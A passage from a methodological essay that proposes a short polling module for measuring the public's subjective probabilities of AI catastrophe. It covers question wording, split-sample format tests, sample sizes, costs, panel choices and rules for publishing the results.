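Stable answers and strong links with policy views, like those that Bullock and colleagues found, could reflect a general mood as easily as a belief about the event. Someone who dislikes AI might answer "70 per cent" for any bad outcome a pollster names. A split-sample experiment could help to tell the two apart by asking half the respondents about a disaster that kills at least a thousand people and the other half about one that kills at least a million. The larger disaster must be less likely, so similar answers from both halves would point to a mood. Rethink Priorities found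 more people expecting extinction within 50 years than within 10, which is some evidence that people do attend to the details.

One check that Potter and colleagues recommend for probability questions is whether people revise their answers sensibly when they learn something relevant. The Harvard result is partial evidence that the answers reflect real beliefs, because people who knew little about the subject changed their answers more than experts did after hearing new arguments, as they should. But newcomers would also change their answers most if they had no belief of their own and adopted the speaker's.

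The hardest test is whether people's answers match their behaviour, and surveys of AI risk have not tried it. Researchers could ask for a probability and check months later whether people who gave high ones had written to a politician, donated to a campaign or changed their career plans. If a person's number stayed much the same in a second interview, fell when the question described a larger disaster and matched what they did, it would be hard to maintain that the pollster had created it. If the number changed with the answer scale and predicted nothing, that objection would be right about that person, even if it was wrong about others in the same sample.

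## A question module that a polling organisation could field

Finding out whether people's probabilities are stable and match their behaviour would take months of repeated interviews. Most polls have room for only a few minutes of questions, often in a questionnaire shared with other clients. The eight questions below are designed for such polls, and an American firm could field them online with little change.

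### The questions

1. Trend question. The firm asks one of its existing questions about AI, word for word and with the usual answers.
2. Practice question. "The next questions ask for the chance that something will happen, as a number from 0 (it cannot happen) to 100 (it is certain to happen). You can use any number, such as 3, 48 or 97, and decimals such as 0.2. What is the chance that you will go to a food shop in the next two days? And in the next two weeks?"
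3. Job question, for employees only. "What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that you will lose your main job within the next 12 months?"
4. Unemployment question. "Of all the people who have a job or are looking for one, the unemployment rate is the percentage who don't have one. What do you think the average rate in the United States will be in 2030? Please divide 100 points among these ranges, with more points for the ones you think more likely."
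   - One random half sees: below 4 per cent, 4 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 12, 12 to 20, and 20 or more.
   - The other half sees: below 4 per cent, 4 to 8, 8 to 12, 12 to 20, 20 to 30, and 30 or more.
   - Anyone who puts points in the top range then gives the highest rate they think possible.
5. Outcomes question. "Think about the effect AI will have on people's lives in the long run. Please divide 100 points among these outcomes: extremely good, such as an end to most diseases; more good than bad; large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out; little effect either way; more bad than good; extremely bad, such as human extinction."
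6. Catastrophe question. "What is the chance that, before 2036, AI systems acting against the instructions of the people who run them will cause at least a million deaths within 12 months? Please don't count attacks in which people use AI as a weapon."
   - One random half answers on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Anyone who answers 5 or less then chooses between "no chance at all", less than 0.001 per cent, 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, and 1 to 5.
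   - The other half completes "a 1-in-X chance" or ticks "no chance at all".
7. Fifty question, for anyone who answers 50 per cent or "1 in 2" to the job or catastrophe question. "Do you think it is about as likely to happen as not, or are you unsure what the chance is?"
8. Earlier-view question, straight after the catastrophe question. "Did you already have an idea of this chance before today?" The answers are "yes, a fairly exact one", "yes, a rough one" and "no, I came up with it during this survey".

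### Why the questions take this form

The trend question comes first so that thinking about numbers cannot affect the answers. YouGov could ask how concerned people are that AI will end the human race and still compare the result with 2023. The probabilities people gave later would show roughly what those answers mean. If the middle half of the "somewhat concerned" gave the catastrophe a chance of between 5 and 15 per cent, YouGov's older polls would become easier to interpret. If the middle half ranged from 0.1 to 40 per cent, readers would know not to treat concern as a measure of probability.

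Delavande and Manski (2010), in *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, also asked everyone both verbal and numerical questions, but put the numerical ones first. They thought it would be useful to ask some people only verbal questions and others only numerical ones, but that would have left too few people in each group. The order mattered less to them than it would to a polling firm, because they had no earlier series to keep comparable.

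The New York Fed's practice question is about moving home in the next year. The pair about shopping has the advantage of revealing inconsistent answers, because the chance of shopping within two weeks can't be lower than the chance of shopping within two days. In *Touching beliefs*, Maffioli and Mohanan (2018) used a similar pair about going to market with 300 villagers in India, a third of whom had no schooling, and found that the villagers understood it well.

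The introduction includes sample numbers but leaves out the phrases that economists often attach to them, because those phrases could raise answers about very rare events. The numbers themselves seem fairly harmless, since Delavande and Manski used a similar list and their respondents' answers did not cluster around the listed numbers.

For percentages, the best display is probably a line from 0 to 100 with a box that shows the number. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned respondents in a representative Dutch sample to an open question, a line, or a line with a magnifier. Both lines drew fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100 than the open question, especially from people who were poor with numbers, and respondents liked the plain line best. Letting people click on the line seems better than making them drag a handle. Maffioli and Mohanan cite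 web experiments in which draggable sliders gave less educated people more trouble. The line should start without a mark, so that nobody can submit a default answer by accident.

The job question doesn't mention AI because it is a check on the sample. It closely follows a New York Fed question. FOX 5 NY's *As prices increase, Americans more pessimistic about finances, new survey shows* (2026) gives the average answer to that question in May 2026 as 15.1 per cent. A firm that got 30 per cent would know, before it looked at the answers about AI, that its respondents were unusual or used unusually high numbers. The New York Fed lets anyone reuse its questions for free, as long as they don't suggest that it endorses their survey.

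Both versions of the unemployment question have six ranges and a boundary at 12 per cent, but the first has two ranges above 12 per cent and the second has three. Someone who spread points evenly across the ranges without thinking would put 33 points above 12 per cent in the first version and 50 in the second. People with real forecasts should put about the same number above 12 per cent in either version, so the difference between the two halves of the sample shows how much the layout affects the answers.

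The outcomes question adapts the one AI researchers answered. It splits "neutral" into two options so that people like Anna and Clara would give different answers. An analyst can add the points for the two options to compare the public with the researchers, but the extra option may attract points.

The catastrophe question's finer options below 5 per cent extend a method from the swine flu study, *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011), which used finer options only for answers of 0 or 1. The college graduates' median for extinction by AI was 2 per cent, so using them only for those answers would have missed at least half of the graduates. Starting at 5 per cent includes more of the people who may have meant something much smaller.

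The 1-in-X version needs a box for "no chance at all", since no value of X gives zero. If X must be a whole number, people who think a disaster is more likely than not, but not certain, also have no accurate answer, because 1 in 2 is an even chance and 1 in 1 is certain. The two halves are therefore best compared by the share of people whose answers fall below a low probability, such as 1 in 1,000.

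The last question is needed because pollsters can't identify people who had no view before being asked just by looking for answers of 50 per cent. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) developed and tested a very similar question in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* People reported an earlier view in 97 per cent of cases on matters nearly everyone has considered, such as whether their own life will end, but in only 8 per cent on matters like the next winner of Malaysia's football league. In the main survey of 3,017 Americans, 65 per cent of those asked already had an expectation about their own risk of unemployment, and about half had one about the national unemployment rate.

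People without an earlier view were also easier to influence. When the introduction to a question about investment returns mentioned 20 per cent instead of 2, their forecasts rose by 4.9 points, compared with 2.6 among people who already had an expectation. The same comparison could be made for the catastrophe question. If the gap between the two formats is much smaller among people who already had a view, their answers deserve more trust than other people's.

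### How many people to ask

Splitting a sample of 1,000 leaves 500 people with each version. Suppose that individual answers have a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard error of the difference between the two halves' averages is then

28 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 1.77 points,

and the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points. The 28 is an assumption. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of 29, and the public's answers about AI and subjective experience by 2100 had one of 36.

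Weighting widens the margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey had a design effect of 1.68, meaning that the variance of its estimates was 1.68 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. The same design effect here would multiply the margin by √1.68, or about 1.3, raising it from 3.5 to 4.5 points. Each half-sample of 500 would then be about as precise as a simple random sample of 300 people.

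With a margin of 4.5 points, the poll would miss a true difference of 4.5 points about half the time. The difference has to be about 6.4 points for the poll to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Suppose 30 per cent of the sample spread their points evenly across the ranges in the unemployment question and the rest gave real forecasts. In an earlier experiment, about that share of Americans filled every range. The two halves' averages would then be 5 points apart, and a sample of 1,000 would detect this only about three times in five.

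Tracking changes in rare answers takes a much larger sample. Suppose 5 per cent of adults put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent, and a year later 7 per cent do. With 1,000 people in each poll and the same design effect, the margin of error on the change is 2.7 points, so the rise could not be distinguished from chance. A polling organisation would need about 3,700 people in each poll to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. A two-point shift in the average answer would hardly matter, but this rise would increase the number of people who might organise a protest by two-fifths.

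Splitting the sample also leaves few people in some subgroups. Only 115 of Annenberg's 1,330 respondents were political independents. The same share of a sample of 1,000 would be 86 people, or 43 in each half, and the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 15 points. A firm that wants to compare independents, or young workers, across formats should buy extra respondents from that group or combine several waves.

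### Minutes and modes

The best evidence on response times comes from Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues, who timed people answering the New York Fed's bin question on inflation. The average was 117 seconds in Britain and 183 in the United States. The midpoint method, in which people only choose between two ranges at a time, took about 110 and 167 seconds.

Two of the module's eight questions ask people to divide points among six boxes instead of ten. If each of these takes one and a half to two and a half minutes, and the other six questions average 20 seconds, the module takes five to seven minutes. It could take longer, because Andre and colleagues found that people without an earlier expectation spent 16 per cent more time on a question.

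Few people seem to give up because of the format. When Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues gave people the standard bins, 8 dropped out and 200 finished in Britain, while 40 dropped out and 2,003 finished in the United States. In Delavande and Manski's election survey, fewer than 1 per cent of those who started skipped the probability questions. But both studies used people who had already agreed to answer surveys regularly, so newly recruited people might be less patient.

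The module is designed for the web. Potter and colleagues say that online surveys cost less and make graphics and randomisation easy. They describe a randomised experiment in which slightly more people gave an inflation forecast online than face to face.

On the telephone, respondents can't see the line or the list of ranges, and an interviewer would have to keep a running total of their points. Some people still need a telephone version. Members of the British panel described in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) completed about 10 per cent of surveys by phone. Interviewers could ask telephone respondents for the chance that the unemployment rate is above 8 per cent and the chance that it is above 12 per cent, since both web versions use those boundaries. They could read out the 1-in-X question unchanged.

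### What it would cost

The cheapest way to reach a random sample is an omnibus, a survey in which several clients share one questionnaire. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, charges $1,000 each for the first five questions put to 1,000 American adults, $850 each for the next five and $750 each after that. It counts up to four rows of a grid as one question, so the module and its follow-ups come to about twelve questions and $10,750. NORC would probably quote more, because these prices are for simple closed questions and many of the module's questions ask for numbers. SSRS's *National Omnibus Survey* also starts at $1,000 a question and runs every week, and SSRS lists wording experiments among its uses.

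A separate survey costs more. RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing*, which covers parents of school-age children, gives the following prices:

| Responses | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $13,875 | $25,250 |
| 1,000 | $23,875 | $45,750 |

For a five-minute questionnaire, 500 more responses add $10,000, or $20 each, which implies a fixed charge of $3,875. For a ten-minute questionnaire, each extra response costs $41. Doubling the questionnaire's length therefore costs about as much as doubling the sample, so a firm might do better to drop the outcomes question and interview more people.

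Published prices are a poor guide to what a survey costs the firm that runs it. *Survey Costs* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixed costs, which don't depend on the number of interviews, from variable costs, which do. It reports that contractors in a 28-country European survey disagreed widely about which costs were fixed and which were variable. A polling firm that already has a panel and a weekly questionnaire would spend much less on the module than an outside client would pay.

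Opt-in panels are far cheaper. An undated price list, Centiment's *Go broad or get specific*, offers a nine-minute survey of British workers for $3.75 a response, so 1,000 responses would cost less than $4,000. But careless clicking, which can inflate the share who give a rare answer, can also inflate an average. Suppose 98 per cent of a sample put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent on average, and 2 per cent type random numbers that average 50. The mean is then

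0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 per cent,

almost twice what the attentive respondents believe. An opt-in panel is good enough for testing the wording, and a comparison between random halves still works there, because careless respondents end up in both. For any figure that the firm intends to describe as the opinion of the public, the extra money for a random sample seems well spent.

### Panels that could carry it

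Random selection doesn't remove all the bias, because many people refuse to join a panel and many members skip surveys. In Delavande and Manski's study, about 30 per cent of the people RAND could have recruited joined the panel, and 70 per cent of members answered a typical wave, so only about 21 per cent of potential recruits answered a typical wave. The panel was also better educated than the electorate, as about 45 per cent of those who took part had at least 16 years of schooling. In the British panel, 50 per cent of invited members answered each survey on average.

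The Understanding America Study, run by the University of Southern California, seems well suited to a longer version of the module. It has 15,000 members, enough to follow rare answers and small groups. Its *UAS Brochure* (2023) gives the usual response rate as 70 to 80 per cent of active panelists. The study pays them $10 for a 15-minute survey. Because it interviews the same people repeatedly, researchers could check whether a person's answer stays the same.

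The New York Fed's consumer survey would be another candidate, though its members are more used to answering in percentages than most people and stay in the panel for only a year. An omnibus survey such as SSRS's is better for a firm that wants a quick national figure.

### Rules for publishing the results

A polling organisation should publish the quartiles and the share of respondents who answered 50 next to any average, and say how many of those respondents were unsure. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the public is divided or unsure.

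For a rare event, results from both formats belong in the same table, with equal prominence. If respondents asked for a percentage give a median of 3 per cent and those asked for a 1-in-X answer give a median of 1 in 20,000, the public's answer depends on the response format. An average of the two medians would describe neither group.

The polling organisation should not publish a single "public probability of doom" in any release. That figure would hide the effect of the format, the spread of answers and the number of people who had no view before the interview. It could also lead readers to treat a million deaths and human extinction as the same event.

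Because people round their answers, the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 answer below 10, 20 answer exactly 10, and the rest answer 20 or more. If 11 of those who answered 10 changed to 20, the plain median would jump from 10 to 20. The New York Fed interpolates its medians, as its *Center for Microeconomic Data* explains. Interpolation spreads the people who answered 10 over a small interval around it, which reduces such jumps. The firm should say which kind of median it uses and use it consistently.

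A release that followed these rules might read like this, with invented figures: "Among adults asked for a percentage, half put the chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths before 2036 between 0.5 and 20 per cent. The median answer was 4 per cent. Twelve per cent answered 50 per cent, and most of them were unsure. A separate group, half the sample, was asked for a 1-in-X chance and gave a median of 1 in 5,000. Six in ten had no figure in mind before the survey." The firm should also publish the full wording, both layouts of the unemployment question, the design effect and the anonymous individual answers with their weights.

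### What pollsters would object to

The most practical objection is that the module burdens respondents, and this is largely right. They could answer thirty or forty ordinary questions in the seven minutes it takes. A firm that needs to cover schools, jobs, deepfakes and data centres in one poll would be unwise to give up that space every month. It could run the module once or twice a year and ask its verbal questions in between. A short version with the trend, practice, catastrophe and earlier-view questions would take about two minutes.

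Pollsters may also object that numbers give a false impression of precision. The worry is fair, because 4.3 per cent looks more exact than "somewhat likely" and many people invent their answer on the spot. Publishing rounded medians and quartiles helps. But answering in words doesn't make people's views more precise, and it hides how vague they are. The earlier-view question measures that vagueness. If most respondents had no earlier view, the firm should report that as the main finding.

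The objection about headlines is harder to answer, because a public median of 4 per cent is easily mistaken for a forecast that disaster has a 4 per cent chance, when it only records what people think. After the 2016 election, the political scientist Julia Azari and a co-author argued that reporting Hillary Clinton's share of the two-party vote as 52 per cent, plus or minus 2 points, would have been less confusing than reporting her chance of winning. Part of their reason, according to the passage quoted in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), was that people find probabilistic forecasts difficult to understand.

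Pollsters can reduce the risk by leading with the share of people who gave answers in a certain range, such as "One adult in four puts the chance at 20 per cent or more." This is an ordinary poll result with an ordinary margin of error, and it describes what the public believes rather than how likely the disaster is. Some editors will still write "Americans see 4% chance of AI doomsday", whatever the publishing rules.

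### What is ready and what is still an experiment

A firm could use the trend, practice, job and fifty questions in its next poll, because large surveys have asked similar questions for years. It could also use the unemployment question if it publishes both layouts and treats any gap between their results as a measure of error. The earlier-view question has passed tests in economics, but nobody seems to have tried it on AI risk.

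The outcomes question has worked with AI researchers, who are used to numbers. Before relying on it for the public, a firm should ask a few dozen people to talk through their answers, especially to "cancel out" and "little effect". People may also find it easier to divide points with a drawing tool. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan found that the fewest people dropped out when they could draw the distribution with a mouse. The tool is free and works with common survey software. However, all the participants used computers, and many people answer polls on a phone.

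The catastrophe question is still an experiment in both formats. The firm could sensibly start by testing it on an opt-in panel, then run two waves on a random sample some months apart. If a format gave nearly the same shares of answers above 1 in 1,000 and above 1 in 10 in both waves, the firm could begin to report changes within that format. It would have a case for publishing the level as a finding about the public only if the two formats also agreed with each other, at least among people who already had a view. Until then, the firm should present the results as a test of the question.
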